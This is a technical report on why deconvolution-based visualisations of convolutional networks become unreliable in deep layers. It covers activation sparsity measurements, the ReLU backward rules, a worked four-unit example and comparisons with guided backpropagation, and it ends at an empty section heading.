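# Why deconvolution-based explanations become unreliable in the deep layers of neural networks

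## What is a deconvolution-based explanation, and what is it meant to show?

Deconvolution is a technique for making pictures of what happens inside a neural network that classifies images. It takes a single number from the middle of the network and sends it backwards through the layers below to produce a picture the size of the original image. This picture is meant to show which pattern of pixels produced the number. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University introduced the technique in 2013, when researchers could mostly inspect only a network's first layer. It is less reliable in deeper layers, where many of the numbers can be zero for any one image, and a sharp, convincing picture may depend little on the part of the network it is meant to explain.

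### Inside a convolutional network

The networks in question are convolutional networks. A *filter* in such a network is a small grid of weights, perhaps 7 by 7. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats this. The sums, arranged by position, form a *feature map*, so a layer with 96 filters produces 96 maps. Each cell of a map is a unit, and the number in it is that unit's *activation* for that image. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's answers match the labels on the training images, so nobody designs the filters by hand.

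Each sum then passes through a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit that outputs zero is *silent* for that image. Some layers then apply *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a map. This shrinks the map, and the layer above no longer receives the exact position of each maximum. *Fully connected* layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer below, come near the top. Finally, a softmax turns the last scores into a probability for each class.

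*Depth* is the number of layers between the image and a unit. The patch of image that can affect a unit grows quickly with depth. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) describes a four-layer model trained on images of 150 by 150 pixels. A first-layer unit in this model depended on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, while a fourth-layer unit depended on a patch of 189 by 189, which is larger than the whole image.

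Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, set out to explain a network with eight layers: five convolutional, two fully connected and the softmax. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Each image entered as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and the fifth layer and its pooling left 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers.

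A first-layer filter in such a network is a tiny colour picture that one can print and look at, but a fifth-layer filter is a stack of weights over 384 feature maps, which a person couldn't read if it were printed. Deconvolution is a way around this problem.

### One activation, sent back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus begin with an ordinary forward run. The image goes in, the network computes all its layers, and at every pooling step the program records where in each neighbourhood the maximum sat. They call these records *switches*. Then they choose one activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero, which at the top of the convolutional part means keeping one number out of 9,216. (The experimenters put those zeros there. The zeros that ReLU leaves behind on the forward run are a separate matter, and they are the ones that cause trouble.)

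To get from a layer to the one beneath it, the program performs three operations:

1. It unpools. Suppose four neighbouring units had activations 0, 3, 1 and 0, so that the 3 went up and the switch recorded the second position. If the signal now coming down is 2, unpooling writes 0, 2, 0, 0. Nothing can bring the 1 back, but the 2 lands in the right place.
2. It rectifies, turning any negative value in the descending signal into zero. The reason Zeiler and Fergus give is that forward activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.
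3. It filters, using the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. A forward filter gathers a patch of values into one number. Its transpose spreads one number over a patch, in proportion to the weights.

If $r_l$ is the descending signal at layer $l$, $U_l$ the unpooling with that layer's switches and $F_l^{\top}$ the transposed filters, then one round is

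$$r_{l-1} = F_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{relu}(U_l\, r_l),$$

with the unpooling left out for layers that do not pool. The program repeats this until it reaches the pixels.

Doubling the starting activation doubles every later quantity, because multiplying the input of any of the three operations by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The size of the activation therefore affects the contrast of the picture but not its shape. For a given unit, the shape differs between input images only because the switches differ. Zeiler and Fergus write that, because the switches are specific to the input image, the result resembles a small piece of that image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. The resemblance is easy to see, but it is much harder to establish that the weighting is right, and the doubts about deep layers concern the weighting.

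In the 2014 conference version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus add that the procedure is close to backpropagation, the standard way of computing how an activation changes with each pixel. It differs in that it applies the ReLU to the descending signal itself and omits a normalisation step. They also tried reusing the forward run's record of which units were active and found the pictures "significantly less clear", though clarity is not evidence that a picture is correct.

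### Where the name comes from

The name is older than the technique and a little misleading. In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described a model that learned from images without any labels. Each layer had to express an image $y$ as a sum of feature maps $z_k$ convolved with filters $f_k$, and to do so with as few non-zero entries as it could. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise was

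$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_k z_k * f_k - y \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_k |z_k|.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the image, the second penalises activity in the maps, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Finding the maps for a given image is a deconvolution problem in the signal-processing sense, and the program solved it by running a separate optimisation for each image. The models had no forward network to compute the maps quickly and no pooling. Three-layer models trained on scenes of fruit and vegetables or of city streets learned edges in the first layer, corners and junctions in the second, and boxes and groups of parallel lines in the third.

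In 2011, Zeiler and colleagues introduced a model with pooling and switches. Earlier layered models had trained each layer to reproduce the one below it, so the connection to the image weakened in the upper layers. In the 2011 model, every layer had to reconstruct the image itself, through all the filters and switches below. Zeiler and colleagues were already projecting single activations down to the pixels. For a photograph of a woman, the second-strongest activation in the top layer reconstructed her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and the third-strongest reconstructed mainly her hair. They also noticed that the same top-layer feature map gave quite different reconstructions for different images, because each image had its own switches.

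The 2013 method attached this downward path to an ordinary classifier. It learns nothing itself and only probes an already trained network. In the earlier models, including the 2011 one, the downward path *was* the model, and training adjusted the filters until they reconstructed the image well. The 2013 classifier learned its filters in the upward direction, to get labels right. Its training never tested what the transposed filters produce on the way down, so good reconstruction was an assumption that still needed checking.

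### What the 2013 pictures looked like

Zeiler and Fergus picked random feature maps from layers 2 to 5 and found the nine strongest activations of each in the ImageNet validation images. They projected each activation separately back to pixel space and printed the result beside the image patch it came from.

In layer 2, the pictures showed corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 showed textures, such as mesh patterns, and text. Layer 4 showed features closer to particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The best example is a layer-5 feature map whose nine image patches seemed to have little in common. The projections all highlighted the grass in the background, which would have been hard to guess from the patches alone. Applying the same technique at intervals during training showed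 that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers settled only after 40 to 50.

The pictures that suggest a progression from edges to objects show only each feature map's nine strongest activations across 50,000 images. These extreme cases give little idea of what an ordinary, moderate activation of the same unit means.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find two faults in the network with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had set the ImageNet record in 2012. Its first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and its second-layer pictures contained aliasing, a regular artefact that they traced to the first layer moving its filters in large steps. They cut the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. Top-5 error on the validation set (the share of images whose correct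 label is missing from the network's five best guesses) was 18.1% for their copy of the old network and 16.5% for the new one.

This is good evidence that the pictures can reveal something real, but it covers only the lowest layers, and nobody redesigned layer 5 because of a layer-5 picture. The first fault was visible in the printed filters without any deconvolution, and the second appeared one layer up.

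Zeiler and Fergus offered a different test for the deep layers. They slid a grey square across an image and tracked the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projected picture, the activity fell sharply, and they took this as validation of their other pictures too. The test shows that the projected picture was in the right place. But it covers only the most active map in each of three example images, so it doesn't test weakly active units. It also doesn't show whether the details drawn inside the region are the ones that mattered.

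### Describing a unit, rebuilding an image, explaining a decision

People use back-projected pictures to answer quite different questions, and much of the confusion about deconvolution comes from swapping one question for another.

The panels of nine pictures show what kind of pattern excites a unit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, holds that deconvolution reveals only what a filter has learned to detect, not why the network made a specific prediction. The review also describes the pictures as often generic textures, with little that belongs to the particular case. That seems too strong, because the method's switches tie every picture to one photograph.

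Rebuilding an image is a different task. To find out how much of the photograph a layer still holds, researchers take all of the layer's activations together and look for an image that would reproduce them, which they call inversion. The 2011 model could do something similar, recovering a sharp version of the whole image from the complete set of activations in any of its layers. The 2013 method cannot, and Zeiler and Fergus list it as a general shortcoming that they visualise only a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer. A poor deconvolution is therefore weak evidence that the layer has lost the information.

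The third task is *feature attribution*, which means scoring each part of the input for its contribution to an output or to an internal activation. When the output is the network's classification, the scores should explain that decision. Software has shifted deconvolution firmly toward this use. Captum is an explanation library for PyTorch, and its documentation page *Deconvolution* presents the method as a way to compute attributions for a target output, usually a class score. The program computes gradients backward from the output as usual, except that at each ReLU it passes back only the non-negative part of the signal. A separate Captum routine starts from a chosen unit in a chosen layer, which is closer to what Zeiler and Fergus did.

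The grey-square experiment in "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows that a unit can respond to a different part of an image from the one the network's decision depends on. In one of the three images, the strongest layer-5 map responded to lettering on a car, while the predicted class depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. Anyone who used the picture of the strongest map to explain the predicted class would have been wrong both times, even if each picture accurately showed what its unit responded to.

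In this report, *representativeness* is how closely a layer's activations reflect the features the network bases its decision on. *Reconstruction validity* is how far a back-projected image depends on what drove the chosen activation and shows it correctly.

### Where the method is still in use

Recent surveys disagree about the purpose of deconvolution. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists it among methods that explain a model's outputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) calls it a gradient-based method but says its purpose is to reveal the input patterns that activate specific neurons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, groups it with guided backpropagation, a closely related method that also alters the backward pass at each ReLU. The most useful scheme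 is in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), which adopts it from earlier work. This scheme reserves "attribution" for methods that divide the output score among the input features, so that the shares add up to the score. Deconvolution does not divide the score, and the paper classes it as a "signal" method, one that isolates the patterns that activate units in higher layers.

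Deconvolution plays a minor part in the same survey, which covers about 409 brain-imaging studies published between 2017 and 2025. Rahman and colleagues give three representative studies that used it, but their list of predominant methods includes guided backpropagation and leaves out deconvolution. The omission proves little by itself, because they warn that a method's popularity in this field does not show that it is reliable. More direct evidence comes from a benchmark they discuss, whose designers inserted artificial lesions into brain scans so that they knew where the correct evidence lay, then compared many explanation methods on two pretrained networks. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation did poorly, though Rahman and colleagues do not regard the results as conclusive.

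A comparison of toolkits gives a similar impression. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compares five Python frameworks and lists guided backpropagation for four of them, but its table omits deconvolution, even for Captum, which includes it. The method is still easy to run, and people still use it. *Feature salience* (2026) compared five attribution methods, including Captum's deconvolution with default settings, on images with and without watermarks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that researchers have used deconvolution for qualitative inspection in lung cancer work. The review recommends pairing it with attribution or perturbation methods whenever an individual prediction or a clinical conclusion is at stake.

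Rahman and colleagues judge the method unsuitable for recurrent networks and transformers, because it depends on unpooling and transposed filters, which belong to convolutional networks. Captum's version is easier to misuse because its limits are less obvious. Its documentation warns that every ReLU in the model must be a separate module, since Captum cannot override a ReLU called as a plain function. Captum changes only the ReLUs it can find, so if it finds none, the "deconvolution" it returns is an ordinary gradient.

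## Are most activations in deep layers really zero?

The case against deconvolution in deep layers starts from the claim that, for any one image, most units there output zero. Some papers state this without measuring it. Shafiq and Azim (2021), in *Introspective analysis of convolutional neural networks for improving discrimination performance*, write that sparsity grows with depth and that "more and more filters would go blank", but all the feature maps they show come from the second layer. They also conflate sparsity with blank maps, though a layer can be 90% zeros without containing a single blank map.

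The best measurements come from people who design chips and compress networks, who have counted zeros carefully because multiplying by them wastes time and storing them wastes memory. Their counts mostly support the claim that most activations are zero in the later convolutional layers of the classic ReLU classifiers, but they don't support it for every ReLU network. In a network without ReLU, the claim means little until someone picks a threshold below which an activation's magnitude counts as zero.

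### Four things called sparsity

Suppose a layer has $C$ feature maps of $M$ positions each, and let $a_{c,j}(x)$ be the activation at position $j$ of map $c$ for image $x$. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. With $N$ test images, we can count four different things.

*Activation sparsity* is the share of the layer's units that are silent for one image. Density is $1 - S(x)$.

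$$S(x) = \frac{1}{CM}\sum_{c,j}\,[a_{c,j}(x)=0]$$

The *silence rate* belongs to a single unit and is the share of images for which that unit is silent.

$$q_{c,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\,[a_{c,j}(x)=0]$$

A *dead unit* is silent for every image, so the share of dead units is

$$D = \frac{1}{CM}\sum_{c,j}\,[q_{c,j}=1].$$

*Map emptiness* is the fraction of activations in a feature map that are zero for a given image. A blank map has an emptiness of 1.

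$$E_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\,[a_{c,j}(x)=0]$$

Suppose a layer has two maps of four positions, and two images produce these activations:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Image 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0, 4 |

Activation sparsity is 7/8 for image 1 and 4/8 for image 2. In map B, all the activations are zero for image 1, but only a quarter are zero for image 2. The first unit of map A has a silence rate of 1/2. Three of the eight units (the second and fourth in A and the third in B) are silent for both images, so $D$ is 3/8, though two images are far too few to show that a unit is dead.

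Activation sparsity and the silence rate are easy to confuse because they count the same zeros, so their averages over all images and units are equal (11/16 in this example). But an explanation concerns one image and one unit, and for these the two values can differ greatly.

In real networks, very few of the zeros come from dead units. Albericio, Judd and colleagues (2016) ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through six networks for *Cnvlutin*, their design for a chip that skips multiplications by zero. They found no unit that output zero for every photograph, and only 0.6% of units output zero with 99% probability. Which units output zero therefore depends mostly on the image.

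*Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng et al., 2016) counted zero activations in VGG-16, a widely used classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. It treats each feature map as one neuron and measures the share of its activations that are zero across all positions and 50,000 images. That share was above 90% for 631 neurons, about 5% of the total.

Hu and colleagues call such neurons redundant, and their experiment mostly supports this. They removed the most silent 24 of the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer and the most silent 619 of the 4,096 units in the layer above. Top-5 accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.9%, then rose to 90.3% after retraining. The initial drop shows that these neurons had contributed to the network's accuracy, although it could do without them once retrained.

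### Layer by layer

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to find faults in AlexNet, a network from 2012. In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet and, every 2,000 steps, measured the fraction of each layer's outputs that were non-zero, using the same 50 images each time. In the first convolutional layer, between 48% and 52% of outputs were zero throughout training. Later layers generally had a higher proportion of zeros, and the proportion was much higher in the fully connected layers than in the convolutional ones.

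Across all of AlexNet, only 49.4% of activations were zero. This average is weak evidence for or against the claim about deep layers, because it counts every activation equally and the first layer has 290,400 of them, compared with 4,096 in each of the large fully connected layers near the top. For six networks, including AlexNet and VGG, Rhu and colleagues report an average of 62% zeros during training and a maximum of 93%. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reports similar figures, about 50% to 95%, for the ReLU layers of LeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet during training.

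Albericio and colleagues found a lower share of zeros, between 37% and 50% depending on the network and 44% on average. They counted the values that *enter* each convolutional layer, and many of those have already gone through pooling, which removes zeros.

The VGG-16 figures are the most useful because Hu and colleagues published one for every layer except the last. The table gives the mean percentage of zero activations, counted before the pooling layer that ends each block of convolutional layers.

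| Block | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 31.3 | – |
| 2 | 33.9 | 52.0 | – |
| 3 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 69.9 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 70.8 | 87.3 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 93.2 |
| Fully connected | 75.3 | 74.1 | – |

Zeros become more common with depth, but not steadily. From block 2 onward, the last layer before pooling is the sparsest in its block, and the share of zeros drops in the layer after it. The last convolutional layer, rather than the top layer, is the sparsest in the network. Even there, 93% of the 100,352 units are zero for an average image, which leaves about 6,800 active.

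Pooling always raised density in AlexNet because a max-pooled value is zero only if every value in its window is zero. If a share $p$ of the values are zero and they are scattered independently, a 2 by 2 window is entirely zero with probability $p^4$. Pooling would then reduce 50% zeros to 6%, and VGG-16's 93% to 75%. Rhu and colleagues noticed that real zeros tend to clump together, so the true figure for VGG-16 after pooling should fall between 75% and 93%. "The sparsity of layer 5" is therefore very ambiguous unless one knows whether it was measured before or after pooling.

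Normalisation layers matter in a different way. AlexNet's kind divides each activation by a positive number and so leaves every zero where it was. Batch normalisation, which became common later and usually comes just before the ReLU, can change the count a great deal. It gives the sums in each feature map a learned mean $\beta$ and a learned standard deviation $|\gamma|$. If the sums follow a bell curve, the share that the ReLU turns into zeros is

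$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of zero gives 50% zeros, and a mean one standard deviation below zero gives 84%.

*Joint Regularization on Activations and Weights for Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcut connections, 39.9% of activations remain non-zero after the first layer, then 19.4%, 19.6%, 12.7% and 7.9% in the four stages that follow. The share generally falls with depth, as it does in VGG-16. However, the method pushes activations towards zero during training, so an ordinary ResNet-50 should have a larger share of non-zero activations.

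The clearest exception is in *EBPC* (2019), a paper on compressing feature maps for chips. It covers a network that alternates 1 by 1 convolutions, which expand the number of maps, with 3 by 3 convolutions that process each map separately. Zeros generally made up 25% to 40% of the expanding layers' outputs and 50% to 65% of the 3 by 3 layers' outputs, but only 20% to 35% where the 3 by 3 filter moved in larger steps. In this network, the type of layer affected the share of zeros more than its depth did, and in many layers most activations were not zero.

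### Why the zeros appear

About half of the activations are zero even before training, because with random weights a unit's sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. *EBPC* shows every layer starting at 50% after random initialisation, then moving close to its final level within about the first 15% of training. In AlexNet, the density (the share of activations that are not zero) of every layer except the first dropped sharply at the start of training, while the error was falling fastest, and then partly recovered. Training therefore produces the differences between layers, but it is less clear which part of training causes them.

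The usual explanation for zeros in deep layers is that units there are more specialised. Early units respond to edges and colours, which nearly every photograph contains, while deep units respond to dog faces or lettering, which most photographs lack. Rhu and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and cite Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution pictures in support. Albericio and colleagues similarly suggest that a zero encodes the absence of a feature, and that most features are absent from most places. The idea is sensible, but neither group tested it. Using deconvolution pictures to explain the zeros is also awkward, because those zeros supposedly make the pictures unreliable.

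The nearest thing to a test of whether sparsity depends on specialised features comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random labels, on random inputs, and on an unlimited supply of data, and sparse activations emerged each time. Random labels leave no real classes for a unit to specialise in, and random inputs contain no objects, such as dog faces, for it to detect. Sparsity therefore doesn't require specialised features, at least in the networks they trained. Such features may still explain why the later layers of an image classifier have more zeros than the early ones.

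Negative biases, which are often named as a cause, explain how the zeros arise more than why they do. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a unit's weighted sum of inputs before the ReLU. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 93% of activations are zero. If the values entering the ReLU follow a bell curve, their mean in that layer is about one and a half standard deviations below zero. Negative biases can put the mean that low, but so can mostly negative weights, because the inputs from the layer below are never negative. The measurements above don't distinguish between these two causes.

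Explicit pressure during training can make more activations zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a 2019 experiment in which Georgiadis added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations (an $L_1$ penalty). Sparsity rose by up to 60% relative to its natural level in several ImageNet classifiers. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so the experiment does not show that such pressure created the zeros in AlexNet.

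Another explanation, held by Hu and colleagues, is that networks are too wide and the spare units output zero, but one of their own results is evidence against it. In LeNet, a small digit classifier, a layer of 500 units had 52% zeros. Cutting it to 349 units and continuing training from the old weights reduced zeros to 43%, but a layer of 303 units trained from scratch had 55%. If excess width were the cause, the 303-unit layer should have had fewer zeros than the original, however its training began. This is weak evidence from a single small network, but it suggests that starting weights matter as well as size.

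Dropout, which silences units at random during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them, is the least tested of the candidate explanations. Rhu and colleagues used it at a rate of one half in all their fully connected layers and never trained a version without it. Dropout can't fully explain the sparsity, because VGG-16 normally uses it only in the fully connected layers, and the network's sparsest layer is convolutional.

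### Transformers, and networks with no exact zeros

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which expands its input into a longer list of numbers and then shrinks it. In the original design, a ReLU acts on the expanded list. Li and colleagues found that these activations were sparse in language and vision models, on training and evaluation data, and in layers at all depths. Larger models, with more layers and wider blocks, had a smaller percentage of non-zero entries. It is therefore fair to say that most activations in ReLU transformers are zero, but this is not specific to deep layers.

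Most current language models have dropped the ReLU for smoother functions, chiefly GELU and SiLU:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For $z = -3$, ReLU outputs exactly 0, GELU about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. Networks that use GELU or SiLU therefore have almost no activations that are exactly zero at any depth, so measuring their sparsity requires choosing a magnitude below which an activation counts as zero.

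Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, choose the threshold based on the model's performance. Their rule keeps the largest activations, regardless of sign, until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For the list 6, −2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, the total is 10. With $p = 0.8$ the rule keeps two numbers, a sparsity of 60%. With $p = 0.9$ it keeps three, a sparsity of 40%, even though the activations are the same. They define *critical sparsity* as the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its original performance.

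In Google's Gemma 3 models, the critical sparsity of the expanded activations rose from 50% at one billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. It ranged from 44% to 52% in the Llama 3 models tested, and from 47% to 72% in Qwen2.5, where the largest model did not have the highest value. The figures also varied with the task and with the choice of which activations to cut. Depth had a weak or irregular effect. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that refines a whole text in parallel, the earliest and latest layers tolerated somewhat more sparsity than the middle ones.

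These percentages measure something different from those for VGG-16, though they look comparable. A silent ReLU unit outputs zero, whereas the activations that Szatkowski and colleagues removed were nonzero values that the model could do without. The rule is also sensitive to outliers, because some models have a few enormous activations that make nearly all the others look negligible.

### Checking a particular network

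The premise that most deep activations are zero holds for the later convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and for the feed-forward blocks of transformers that use ReLU. It probably also holds for the last stages of a ResNet. It does not hold for first layers, where about half of the activations are zero, and it can fail deep inside compact networks like the one in *EBPC*. The premise is false as stated for networks built on GELU, SiLU, tanh or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero), because these functions do not systematically produce exact zeros.

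Anyone who can run the network can settle the matter in a few minutes. In PyTorch, if `a` holds a convolutional layer's outputs after the ReLU, arranged by image, map, height and width, then:

```python
zero = (a == 0)
S = zero.float().mean(dim=(1, 2, 3))   # activation sparsity, per image
q = zero.float().mean(dim=0)           # silence rate, per unit
D = zero.all(dim=0).float().mean()     # share of dead units
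E = zero.float().mean(dim=(2, 3))      # emptiness, per image and map
```

The network should be in evaluation mode, since dropout would otherwise add zeros, and the zeros should be counted before any pooling. For a smooth activation function, the first line should be `a.abs() < t`, with results reported for several values of `t`. One image is enough to compute $S$ and $E$. The other two measures need a large and varied sample, and $D$ can only fall as more images are added.

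## What do silent units do to a deconvolution?

A silent unit adds nothing to any activation above it, so a backward pass that retraces how an activation arose should send nothing through that unit. But the backward ReLU in deconvolution depends only on the sign of the descending signal, so positive signal passes through silent units just as it does through active ones.

Silent units matter only in the layers below the chosen unit. Those in its own layer do no harm, because Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation there to zero anyway. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer is therefore more vulnerable to silent units than the last convolutional layer, because signal from a fully connected unit has to pass down through that convolutional layer, where about 93% of units are silent.

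### Three rules for one ReLU

Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward run, and $R$ the signal that reaches the same ReLU from above on the way back. Three common methods pass on different amounts:

$$\text{gradient: } R\,[z>0] \qquad \text{deconvolution: } \max(R,0) \qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \max(R,0)\,[z>0]$$

The gradient rule comes from calculus. If $z$ is negative, a small change in $z$ leaves the ReLU's output at zero, so the derivative is zero. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. The next table shows which methods let the signal through in each case.

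| | $R$ positive | $R$ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Active unit ($z>0$) | all three | gradient only |
| Silent unit ($z\le 0$) | deconvolution only | none |

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the gradient's mask comes from the layers below and the image, while deconvolution's mask comes from the layers above.

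The two methods differ only at the ReLU, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by comparing them one operation at a time. At a convolution, both pass the signal down through the flipped filter. At max pooling, both send the whole signal to the position of the maximum, which deconvolution records in a switch. At the ReLU, the gradient method keeps the signal where the layer's input was positive, while deconvolution keeps it where the descending signal itself is positive. The paper concluded that deconvolution effectively amounts to backpropagating a gradient, and that the gradient method is more general because it also works for units in fully connected layers.

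The algebra is right, but they call the ReLU rule "slightly different", and the size of the difference depends on how many units are silent. If every unit were active, the two methods would differ only in how they treat negative signals. In a layer where 10% of the units are active and there is no pooling above, the gradient can survive in at most that 10%, and *EBPC* notes that this generally makes gradient maps exactly as sparse as the activations. Deconvolution's signal survives wherever $R$ is positive, which is about half of the units if positive and negative signals are equally common, and most of those units are silent.

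Two programs can both offer "deconvolution" and treat the same silent units differently. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried two versions, one with the altered rule at every ReLU and one with it only in the convolutional layers. The second version keeps the ordinary gradient rule in the fully connected layers, so silent units there are blocked.

### A network with four hidden units

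A small network shows how much damage this can do. It has two inputs, four hidden ReLU units without biases, and one output that is a weighted sum of the hidden activations. The input is (2, 1). The backward pass starts at the output with a signal of 1, so the signal $R$ that reaches each hidden unit equals that unit's output weight.

| Hidden unit | Weights | $z$ | Activation | $R$ | Gradient passes | Guided passes | Deconvolution passes |
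|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The last backward step multiplies what each unit passes by that unit's weights and adds up the results:

- Gradient: (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1)
- Guided backpropagation: (1, 0)
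- Deconvolution: (1, 0) + (−1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1)

We can check both methods by changing one input at a time. Raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output to 1.1, and raising the second from 1 to 1.1 lowers it to 0.9. Deconvolution therefore gets both signs wrong, while the gradient gets them right.

The two silent units together add (−2, 1) to the deconvolution, which alone reverses the sign for the first input. For the second input, discarding unit 2's negative signal moves the score from −1 to 0, and silent unit 3 then raises it to 1. Guided backpropagation avoids the reversal, but its score of 0 for the second input still doesn't show that this input lowers the output.

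The reversal has a cause that isn't specific to these numbers. Without a bias, $z$ is the sum of the weights multiplied by the input, so a unit is silent exactly when its weights are orthogonal to the input or point away from it. Any positive signal sent through such a unit adds to the picture a pattern that the input lacked. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the gradient by the input and summing gives the output exactly, which here is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. The same sum for deconvolution is −2 + 1 = −1, and the silent units contribute −3 to it. Negative biases weaken the argument a little, since they can silence a unit that weakly matches the input.

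This network has no pooling, so its deconvolution is also the same for every input. At the input (−1, 1), the output is 2 and the gradient is (−2, 0), but the deconvolution is still (−1, 1). No region of the input space has (−1, 1) as its gradient.

### Deconvolution without switches

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that without pooling there are no switches, so deconvolution shows average salient features and does not explain the individual image.

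Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had already encountered this in practice in *Striving for Simplicity*. They wanted to know whether convolutional networks need pooling, so they replaced the pooling layers with convolutions that move in steps of two. Their ImageNet network had 12 convolutional layers and a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. Without pooling layers, the network had no switches, so they could deconvolve a unit without showing the network a photograph.

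This worked for the first three layers, where the pictures showed simple patterns, but it failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to invariance. While a unit in a lower layer responds to roughly one pattern, which the method can reconstruct from the filters, a unit in a higher layer responds to many different images, so no single picture can represent it unless the method takes a particular photograph into account.

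Guided backpropagation blocks silent units, although the explanation given for it doesn't mention them. It adds the condition $z>0$ to deconvolution, changes nothing else, and worked remarkably well without switches. Both methods were compared on the same network without switches, so the improvement can only have come from the ReLU mask. The original explanation and the one based on silent units probably describe the same problem. A unit that responds to many patterns has positive connections to many units below, most of which are silent for any one photograph. Deconvolution superimposes all of these patterns, while guided backpropagation keeps only those the network detected.

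To supply deconvolution with switches, Springenberg and colleagues then replaced the larger steps with 2 by 2 max pooling after training. In the highest layers, guided backpropagation did equally well with and without switches, whereas deconvolution failed completely without them and looked worse than guided backpropagation even with them. They suspected that adding the pooling after training had put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

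They judged all of this by eye on a few images, so the results are good evidence about sharpness but weak evidence about accuracy. Guided backpropagation fixed the problems of signal flowing through silent units and dependence on switches, but it still discards negative signals, as in the four-unit network.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a mathematical reason why the mask matters so much, at least in networks with random weights. Suppose many random filters look at one image patch. Only the filters that point towards the patch respond, so their average resembles it. Guided backpropagation combines only these filters and so redraws the patch. Deconvolution also includes the silent filters, which point the other way, so the patch cancels out and leaves noise.

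Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat, using an untrained three-layer network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while deconvolution produced noise. When they added a max-pooling layer, still without training the network, deconvolution also produced a recognisable cat.

### Switches where every activation is zero

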